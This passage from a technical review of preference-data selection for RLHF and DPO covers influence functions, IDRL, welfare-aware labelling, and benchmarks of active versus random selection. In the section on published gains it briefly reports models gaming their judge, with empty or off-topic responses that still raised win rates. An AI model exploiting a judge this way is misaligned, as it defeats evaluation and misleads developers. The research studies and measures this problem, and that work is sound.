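Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested whether influence could detect biased annotators. They flipped some of the labels on 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF to favour longer responses (6.56% of the labels) or more flattering ones (4.17%). They then trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B and estimated each pair's influence on a target set free of the bias. The target set for length had 2,629 pairs in which the preferred response was helpful and short, and the one for flattery had 171 pairs in which it was helpful and objective.

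Influence scores ranked a randomly chosen flipped pair as more harmful than a randomly chosen unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery, compared with about 60% for the other scores tested. Influence also detected more flipped pairs than GPT-4o at the same false-alarm rate.

They repeated the test on the original labels. Of the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence on the concise target set, human judges considered 47 mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. This suggests that developers could also spend a labelling budget on second opinions. Rechecking the 100 suspicious pairs could correct 47 labels, more than three times as many as rechecking 100 random pairs, but it would not help a developer choose among pairs that nobody has judged.

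Computing and compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours for 100,000 pairs, and calculating the influence scores then took 92 seconds. A developer who stores the compressed gradients can therefore try a different target set with little extra computation, as long as the model stays the same.

*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) also used known labels. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias trained a reward model with about a billion parameters on roughly 8,500 comparisons of short summaries, without the posts they summarized. They estimated each comparison's influence on 100 held-out pairs, removed the most harmful comparisons and retrained the model. Removing 10% raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant with 1,000 test pairs.

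They compared this with gradient similarity, which replaces H with the identity. Removing the pairs that gradient similarity rated most harmful worked about as well as removing random pairs, and they suggest that curvature matters for finding harmful examples. However, the two methods largely agreed about which examples were worst, so a real difference in their results would be surprising, and the observed difference could be due to chance. Gradient similarity was better at finding helpful examples. Removing the 30% it rated most helpful reduced accuracy to chance level, while removing the 30% that influence rated most helpful reduced it only to about 56%.

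The target can also be a behaviour the developer wants to prevent. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) adapts LESS, the gradient-matching method, to labelled DPO pairs. Its target set contains 150 prompts, each with a harmful response marked as preferred over a harmless one. Training pairs whose gradients align with this set are likely to have taught the model to comply with harmful requests.

### Too much influence

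In their experiment, Zhang and colleagues ranked pairs by how helpful their influence was and got better results from training on the middle third than on the top third. With the top third, the average margin on test pairs kept growing even as the loss got worse. They infer that the model's margins were widening on a few pairs and shrinking on many others.

A fixed v would tend to produce this result. The highest-scoring pairs all have gradients that point roughly along v, so a batch of them is largely redundant. A single update in that direction may help, but v was the right direction only at the starting parameters. Recomputing v during training or updating H after each choice would reduce the problem.

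Zhang and colleagues therefore discard the pairs at both extremes. Computing exact influence for 5,000 pairs took them about ten hours on a model with about a billion parameters, so they use two scores that are faster to compute. These are the signed implicit margin and LossDiff, which is the pair's loss under the current model minus its loss under a copy trained on the target set. They keep the pairs in the middle range on both scores.

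With Llama-3.1-8B, this kept 64% of the training pairs. The trained model beat the supervised model it started from in 84.0% of comparisons on UltraFeedback prompts, compared with 77.6% after training on all the pairs and 74.8% after training on a random 64%. On a 410-million-parameter model, where exact influence was feasible to compute, the scores that take less compute did about as well as exact influence (86.1% against 85.4%).

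All of these pairs had labels, and both scores depend on which response won. LossDiff does suggest a rule for unlabelled pairs, though. If the copy trained on the target set gives the first response a probability of q̂, then averaging LossDiff over its predicted labels gives

q̂ log(q̂/p) + (1 − q̂) log((1 − q̂)/(1 − p)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. It is zero when they agree and grows as they differ more, so the rule would resemble OGC-DPO's gap between p and q̂. Zhang and colleagues used a fifth of their labelled data as the target set, so a developer would have to pay for many labels before the rule could choose any pairs.

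### Errors in deep networks

The derivation assumes that training has converged to a minimum and that one pair shifts the parameters only slightly. Large networks often violate the first assumption. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports fairly accurate influence estimates in small image classifiers but frequent errors in very deep and wide ones. The quality of the estimates also depended on the choice of test examples. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) say the reason for this fragility is unclear and re-examine how researchers validate the estimates.

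Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions perform poorly on language models in most settings. They attribute this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged. More fundamentally, they argue that changes in parameters need not correspond to changes in behaviour. Influence functions include a target partly to address this problem, but the target is usually a loss, and a model can assign a lower loss to the target pairs and still write much the same responses.

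More recent results for influence methods are better in some uses. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) selects training examples and rewrites them to change a model's behaviour. Selecting them by influence, with an approximation to the inverse Hessian, produced stronger and longer-lasting effects than selecting by gradient length, gradient similarity or at random. This is evidence for including a target, which gradient length lacks. According to *Influcoder* (2026), influence methods consistently do well at filtering toxic examples and tracing facts to their sources, but a method based on a model's activations can do better at choosing training data on a larger scale.

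Rough estimates may be enough to find the worst labels in a dataset, as in Min and colleagues' survey. Ranking unlabelled pairs is harder, because an error in q̂ can reverse the sign of the predicted effect even if the influence calculation is exact.

### Choosing between policies

The target can also be the policy that results from the learned reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a language model is itself a policy. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, choose queries that help identify the best policy, without trying to learn the whole reward function. Their method, IDRL, selects the queries before the answers are known.

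They illustrate the idea with a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. Only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn every reward equally well would ask about all four.

Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw several reward functions that fit the answers so far, and train a policy for each.
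2. Find the two policies whose difference in expected total reward is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question whose answer is expected to reduce that uncertainty most.
4. Update the beliefs about the reward. Retrain the candidate policies at intervals.

If the reward is linear and the uncertainty about its weights is Gaussian, the difference between two policies depends on a vector d, the difference in their average features. Its variance is dᵀM⁻¹d. One more preference label is expected to reduce this by about

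p(1 − p)(dᵀM⁻¹φ)² / (1 + p(1 − p)φᵀM⁻¹φ).

The label Y doesn't appear, so the developer needs no outside prediction. Suppose M again has entries of 10 and 1, and the two policies differ only in completeness. Pair B would reduce the variance by 3.9%, D by 2.9%, C by 0.3% and A by 0.1%. D has a larger average effect than B on a completeness target, but D's label also depends on the politeness weight, which is poorly known, so a label for B gives clearer evidence about completeness. If the policies differed only in politeness, C would reduce the variance most and B wouldn't reduce it at all.

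Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL with simulated answers. In two tasks, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and the method could ask for 20 ratings of short clips. With IDRL, the final policy fell short of the best achievable reward by 2.4 in one task and 2.2 in the other, compared with 11.8 and 15 with random queries, and 13.3 and 17.2 with queries chosen for information about the reward function. IDRL's learned reward was accurate where the choice of policy depended on it, but not necessarily more accurate overall.

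IDRL's advantage was less consistent with preference comparisons. In a driving simulator, it was only slightly better than information gain. Across eight standard robot-control tasks with 1,400 comparisons each, it learned faster on average but did worse than random selection in a few tasks. It also took about 80 hours per run instead of 20 because it had to train extra policies.

Lindner and colleagues also tested expected policy divergence, a baseline that selects the query that would change the current policy most. It was less efficient than IDRL in small grid worlds, and they argue that changing the policy as much as possible is the wrong goal. The objection to seeking large parameter changes therefore also applies to seeking large changes in behaviour.

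For language models, the candidate policies would be several separately trained models, which would take a lot of compute. Double Thompson sampling avoids most of this compute by using each reward head's highest-scoring response in place of a policy.

### Ignoring differences that don't affect behaviour

Many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves that two reward functions must differ only by a constant to be equivalent in every possible task, even when combined with another reward. Such a constant doesn't affect preference comparisons. But in a particular task, many other differences may not affect behaviour either, and labels that resolve them are wasted.

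Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the developer define similarity between reward functions, for example as ranking a chosen set of responses in the same order. Before each query, their method draws pairs of reward functions that fit the existing answers. It then selects the query expected to make plausible reward functions most similar by that definition, averaging over the possible answers so that it needs no label in advance.

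In the earlier example with three equally plausible politeness weights, information gain selected C. Suppose the developer will use the reward only to rank equally polite responses. Information gain would still select C, but all three reward functions already agree on every such ranking, so another label has no value and Ellis and colleagues' score is the same for every pair.

They compared their method with information gain in three settings where the queries differed from the eventual use. The first used artificial features whose distribution changed. In the second, the method learned where one robot arm should hold a spoon and applied the result to a different arm. The third used Reddit comments from SHP, with queries about veterinary advice and tests on philosophy discussions. Their method did better in all three.

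Ellis and colleagues used real Reddit comments but simulated the preferences from features such as readability and sentiment, and about 95% of the answers matched the assumed reward. They did not include random selection in these comparisons, so the results show only that their target improved on information gain. They also leave extending the method to deep neural networks for future work, because it needs samples from the distribution of plausible reward functions.

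### A social objective

Ding and colleagues divide labels among people using welfare-aware preference acquisition (WAPA), a rule with a social target. An AI model's predictions serve as labels for the pairs that the budget does not cover. The model predicts some people's choices better than others', so a rule that maximises average accuracy may leave some people poorly represented.

Each person has a utility U, which is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that represent them. The value of a new label for that person is roughly proportional to

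estimated error × w × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1).

The estimated error is the one from the previous section, calculated from other models' predictions before the label is known. The weight w lets the developer favour a particular group. The parameter ρ controls how much more improvements count for people with low utility. With ρ = 1, everyone's improvements count equally, apart from the effect of w. With ρ = −5, the same reduction in error counts 58% more for someone with a utility of 0.77 than for someone with a utility of 0.87.

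The method repeatedly selects the most valuable label and updates that person's utility. Ding and colleagues prove that this finds the best allocation according to the estimated objective, though the estimates may be wrong.

The test used synthetic preferences for simulated people from four regions and obtained true labels for 20% of the comparisons. With ρ = 1, doubling the weight on a randomly chosen tenth of the people raised that group's utility by 9 to 10 percentage points. It also gave the group more than a third of the labeling budget and lowered average utility across all the people. Setting ρ to −5 reduced the group's share of the budget and the drop in average utility, but it also reduced the group's gain.

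These figures measure the quality of the training labels. Ding and colleagues also used the labels to train their Qwen model with DPO. On average, WAPA recovered 75% to 86% of the improvement in preference prediction that true labels for every comparison would have brought, while BAL-PM recovered 50% to 59%. The welfare settings had little effect on the trained model. In the two regions where they compared four settings, each measure of utility varied by at most 0.13 points for people in the training data. Shared training may spread the benefit of one person's labels to others, so even a large change in who supplies the labels may have little effect on whom the model serves.

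### What the target leaves out

If only completeness counts, the rule based on average absolute effect selects D. But D's gradient is (2, 2), so its label changes the politeness weight as much as the completeness weight. Any resulting harm would not show up in the target loss, because the loss includes no responses that differ in politeness.

Min and colleagues' results show this problem in practice. Of the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence on the concise target set, 38 had correct labels and another 15 were ties. Some longer responses are better, so removing all 100 pairs could bias the model too far toward short ones. They found that flipping labels with harmful influence improved accuracy on the target sets, but those sets favour concise or less flattering responses by design.

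The target set also has to resemble the data. When Min and colleagues replaced their HH-RLHF target pairs with pairs from HelpSteer2, the rate at which influence ranked flipped pairs above unflipped ones fell to 62%, close to the other methods. Fifty well-chosen target pairs were enough to detect the biases they had introduced, but a single known bias is easy to specify, and general helpfulness may need many more pairs. Zhang and colleagues used 3,000 pairs to estimate influence, about four times the largest label budget in Muldrew and colleagues' experiments.

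A policy target has the same limitation. Lindner and colleagues warn that IDRL may be a poor way to learn a reward for use in other environments, because it is designed to avoid questions that do not matter in the current one. In their example, the robot never learns whether the person likes pears, so if a new route made a pear available, it would have to ask.

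## Comparisons with random selection, and what selection costs

Researchers who propose a selection rule usually test it themselves, choosing the settings, the competing rules and the measure of success. In two comparisons from 2026, existing active-learning rules did not reliably beat random selection.

### Active Preference Learning on newer models

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested Active Preference Learning, Muldrew and colleagues' rule, which filters prompts by entropy and then selects the pairs with the largest margins. Lee and colleagues trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the model writes new responses throughout training. They used 10,000 examples from each of three datasets: the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, its helpfulness part, and UltraFeedback, which contains general instructions.

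Oh and colleagues used three public reward models and three versions of GPT-5 as annotators in different runs. In each run, the annotator that labelled the pairs also compared the trained model's responses with those of the supervised model that training started from. The researchers separately measured general ability as average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

They found no consistent gain in win rate from active selection, which took about 20 times as long per cycle. Random selection had the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of data, model and judge, including all six with a GPT-5 judge:

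| Data and judge | Model | Win rate: random, active | Accuracy change in points: random, active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5%, 78.5% | +0.06, +1.18 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1%, 66.4% | +0.48, +0.71 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5%, 65.1% | +0.33, +0.79 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4%, 49.1% | +0.31, −0.04 |
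| UltraFeedback, GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1%, 51.6% | −0.09, −0.06 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7%, 49.0% | +0.09, +0.05 |

With these judges, active selection did worse than random selection by 3 to 19 points. On UltraFeedback, two of the three actively trained models won slightly less than half their comparisons with the model they started from. On the harmlessness data, active selection gave higher benchmark accuracy for all three models, but by about one point at most.

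### Collapsed runs

Oh and colleagues found the clearest benefit of active selection on Gemma-2B with the harmlessness data. With Beaver, a reward model they chose for its focus on safety, average benchmark accuracy changed by −9.55 ± 15.90 points under random selection and by +0.06 ± 0.36 under active selection. With DeBERTa, a weaker reward model, it changed by −12.35 ± 14.08 under random selection and by −0.39 ± 0.84 under active selection. They suggest that active selection may make training more stable when a model is prone to collapse.

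Each figure averages only three runs. A mean of −9.55 with a standard deviation of 15.90 is consistent with one run losing about 28 points and the other two hardly changing. Six of the 27 random-selection results and three of the active-selection results have this pattern. In one of those three, a Llama model trained on UltraFeedback with DeBERTa as the judge, accuracy fell by 9.42 ± 18.90 points under active selection and rose by 1.11 ± 0.57 points under random selection.

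If each such result reflects one collapsed run, random selection had six collapses in 81 runs and active selection had three. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about half the time, so this is weak evidence that active selection prevents collapse.

### Fresh responses or badly chosen pairs

Oh and colleagues suggest that random selection did so well because a model with strong pretraining needs only small adjustments, and its newly generated responses are already informative. Random pairs would then provide enough variety with almost no overhead.

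This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure how informative the pools were or compare fresh responses with old ones. They trained their largest model only on UltraFeedback and only with GPT-5 judges, so it is hard to separate the effect of a stronger model from those of the data and the judge. If the explanation were right, the two methods should also roughly tie, so it does not account for active selection losing by up to 19 points.

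Active Preference Learning may have chosen worse pairs than random selection would. Yang and colleagues also found that training a model that had already learned something about preferences on the pairs with the largest margins gave worse results than training it on random pairs. Muldrew and colleagues stopped at 768 labels, while Oh and colleagues' settings imply about 10,000 per run (625 steps of 64 pairs, with each pair used four times). Oh and colleagues therefore selected most of their pairs after the early stage in which large margins might help. They report results at the end of training, which could miss an early reduction in the labels needed.

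If selection adds little when responses are fresh, rules based on near-ties, gradients or information should also do little better than random selection. If the problem is choosing pairs with large implicit margins, another rule might work. Asghari and colleagues provide some evidence for the second explanation, since their disagreement rule beat random selection from equally fresh responses. Lin and colleagues also generated new responses in every round, and ActiveDPO usually finished ahead of random selection.

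Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active rule. They call it uncertainty-based, although its second stage chooses the pairs the model ranks most confidently. Their results are good evidence against using this rule by default for models of this size, but the experiments included no gradient-based rule.

### Nine selection methods on the same prompts

*ActiveUltraFeedback* compares nine ways of choosing which two responses to label for each prompt. Thirty open models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, wrote the responses to about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. An ensemble of reward heads estimated the uncertainty, and a large Qwen model supplied the labels. The researchers then used each method's pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

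The table shows the gains for seven of the methods, in percentage points over the untrained starting model. The DPO column gives the average gain across four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general preference. The other column gives the gain on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

| Method | Pair it chooses | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 4.6 | 27.8 |
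| Infomax | The pair with the most uncertain preference | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that could each be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong response and its closest rival | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | A plausible best and a plausible worst response | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible quality gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DeltaQwen | A large Qwen model's response and a small one's | 13.7 | 10.0 |

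The three existing active-learning rules (infomax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB) all did worse than random selection for DPO. Double Thompson sampling had done very well in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments, where the aim was to find the best of 100 responses. Here it found good responses but paired them with others nearly as good. On the judge's five-point scale, its preferred responses averaged 4.86 and its rejected ones 4.58. For DRTS, one of the paper's two new methods, the averages were 4.75 and 1.97.

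Large predicted gaps therefore helped in this experiment, although large margins had hurt in Oh and colleagues' tests with GPT-5 judges. The response pools were very different, and models of widely varying ability wrote the responses for *ActiveUltraFeedback*, so many of the predicted gaps reflected real differences in quality. DRTS did much worse when the pool contained only responses from the 15 largest models. Its predicted gaps also came from heads built on a reward model already trained on other preference data, whereas Active Preference Learning uses the implicit reward of the model being trained.

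DeltaQwen used no annotator, yet had the best DPO result. It always treats the response from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as better than the one from the 0.6-billion-parameter model. A developer who only wants to improve performance on common tasks with DPO may therefore be able to skip labelling. The method did much worse than random selection for reward modelling, and its performance fell sharply with two alternatives to DPO. Random selection did well with those alternatives, but only with large datasets.

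None of the nine methods uses gradients. Lin and colleagues compared gradient-based, margin-based and random selection in one pipeline, but they were testing their own method. Vu and colleagues independently compared ActiveDPO with random selection, but they left out the largest-margin rule and required ActiveDPO to get a label on every objective. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* compares several rules under the same conditions, but trains only a linear reward on frozen features. This isolates the effect of selection, but it cannot test whether gradients through a whole language model are useful.

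### Why published gains are hard to compare

The choice of simulated annotator can reverse a result. With DeBERTa as the annotator on UltraFeedback, random selection beat Active Preference Learning by 11 to 37 points on three models. With Skywork, another reward model, active selection was ahead on the same three models by 3 to 19 points. A reward model with a higher benchmark score is not necessarily a better annotator. *ActiveUltraFeedback* reports that one reward model outperformed the paper's chosen annotator on RewardBench 2 but produced labels that trained significantly worse language models.

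People's preferences also vary more than a single reward model's do. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one annotator to another. Asghari and colleagues reproduce some of this noise by sampling each label from a predicted preference, but all their labels reflect one set of rewards. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the response with the higher average score always wins, so even near-ties are labeled consistently. A rule that chooses near-ties could look better under these conditions than with human labels.

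Many experiments also use one model as both annotator and judge, which rewards the language model being trained for exploiting the judge's flaws. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, Gemma-2B's responses initially averaged 206 characters, but by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. The win rate according to Beaver had nevertheless risen above 70%. When asked what naphthalene does, a Llama model trained with DeBERTa replied with a remark about an election. Asghari and colleagues measure performance only by win rate, using the judge that also supplied the labels, so their results would not show a loss of ability that this judge failed to detect.

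Small numbers of runs also make these comparisons less reliable. DeltaUCB's main result on RewardBench 2 was a gain of 33.9 points, but its average gain across five random seeds was only 28.2, with a standard deviation of 1.1. DRTS's gain fell from 31.2 to 27.7. Both averages are close to random selection's single result of 27.8. The repeated runs may have used different settings, because the researchers tuned the active methods separately for DPO and reward modelling. The DPO gains held up much better, at 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB, more than twice the gain from random selection.

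Tuning can favour active rules over random selection. The researchers searched for the best ensemble settings for each active method, but random selection has no such settings to adjust. Reporting the best of several versions of a method tends to raise its score even if the versions differ only by chance. A developer with a small label budget cannot repeat that search without buying more labels.

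The choice of baselines also matters. Oh and colleagues left out the smallest-margin rule, and Belakaria and colleagues compared SHARP only with ordinary DPO. A baseline that is included may still not match how a developer would use the rule. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, each feature difference is always the better response's features minus the worse one's. One baseline selects pairs whose lower bound on the margin is below a threshold, so it can detect pairs that the model confidently ranks the wrong way, because their margins are negative. A developer couldn't do this before labelling, because they wouldn't know which response was better.

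The terminology adds to the confusion. Shen and colleagues cite Muldrew and colleagues for both entropy sampling, which they define as choosing predictions close to 0.5, and the largest-difference rule, which chooses predictions far from 0.5. Muldrew and colleagues do use entropy to filter prompts, but it does not measure uncertainty about which response people would prefer.

These experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Oh and colleagues suggest that larger models may have even less to gain from selection, but say that these models may also behave differently in training. Without a direct test, there is little basis for assuming that a gain or a failure at this size would carry over to the largest current models.

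### When selection pays for itself

Selection is worth paying for when it saves more in labels than it costs in computing. Suppose random selection needs N labels to reach a given level of quality, and a rule can reach it with a fraction f fewer. Let c be the price of a label and k the extra cost of generating and scoring the pool for each label bought. The developer saves fNc and spends (1 − f)Nk, so the rule pays for itself when

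f > k / (c + k).

In Oh and colleagues' experiments on an H200 GPU, one cycle took 8.95 seconds with random selection and 180.93 seconds with active selection, or 20.2 times as long. If each cycle labels a batch of 64 pairs, as their settings suggest, active selection adds 2.7 seconds per label. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the added time costs about a fifth of a cent per label.

The table shows the saving in labels needed to cover this cost, and the saving needed if selection took three times as much computing. Banerjee and colleagues estimated the prices for AI and crowdworker labels, and the expert price is an assumption.

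| Type of label | Price | Saving needed | Saving needed at three times the computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $0.01 | 18% | 40% |
| AI | $0.02 | 10% | 25% |
| Crowdworker | $1.30 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Expert | $20 | 0.01% | 0.03% |

The twentyfold overhead is a serious objection when AI supplies the labels, but it matters much less when people do. At 56 seconds per judgement, labelling 64 pairs would take one person an hour, and selection would add about three minutes. Even if the timings were for a single label instead of a batch, the rule would need to save only about 10% of crowdworkers' labels. The stronger objection to Active Preference Learning, which applies whatever labels cost, is that Oh and colleagues found no reliable improvement from it.

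The last column accounts for the extra computation a gradient-based rule needs. A margin rule needs each response's probability under the current model and the reference model. If the developer records the current model's probability while generating the response, scoring takes one more forward pass, through the reference model. A difference gradient takes a forward and a backward pass through the current model and does not need the reference model. With LoRA, the backward pass takes roughly as much computation as the forward pass, because the frozen weights need no gradients. Keeping a separate gradient for each response also makes it harder for a GPU to process many responses efficiently at once.

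Both kinds of rule also require generating the pool, which can take more compute than scoring it because a language model writes one token at a time. In each round, Lin and colleagues generated 3,000 responses to select 50 pairs, or 60 responses per label, while random selection needs only two. Switching from margins to gradients would not change the compute used for generation, so it would probably less than triple the total for a pool of the same size.

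Generating the pool of responses sometimes takes no extra computing. Asghari and colleagues' random baseline also generated sixteen responses per prompt, because the training method used them to update the language model, so selection added only the computing for the small reward heads. *ActiveUltraFeedback*, by contrast, requires responses from 30 models for each label. The researchers found that using only the five largest and five smallest models gave competitive results, which would cut the number of responses by two-thirds.

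A large enough saving in labels could justify even an expensive pool. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 labels gave better DPO results than 60,000 labels on random pairs. At 10,000 labels, the fraction of labels saved, f, is at least five-sixths, so a developer could spend up to $6.50 on selection for each $1.30 label and still break even. If human labels gave the same result, the developer would save at least $65,000 on annotation. For reward modelling, however, it took about 40,000 labels to match training on the complete original dataset.

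Small projects have less to gain from a selection rule. In Muldrew and colleagues' clearest result, random selection needed about 256 more labels to match the margin rule. At $1.30 to $1.55 each, those labels would cost $330 to $400, which might be less than the cost of an engineer's time to build and check the selection system.
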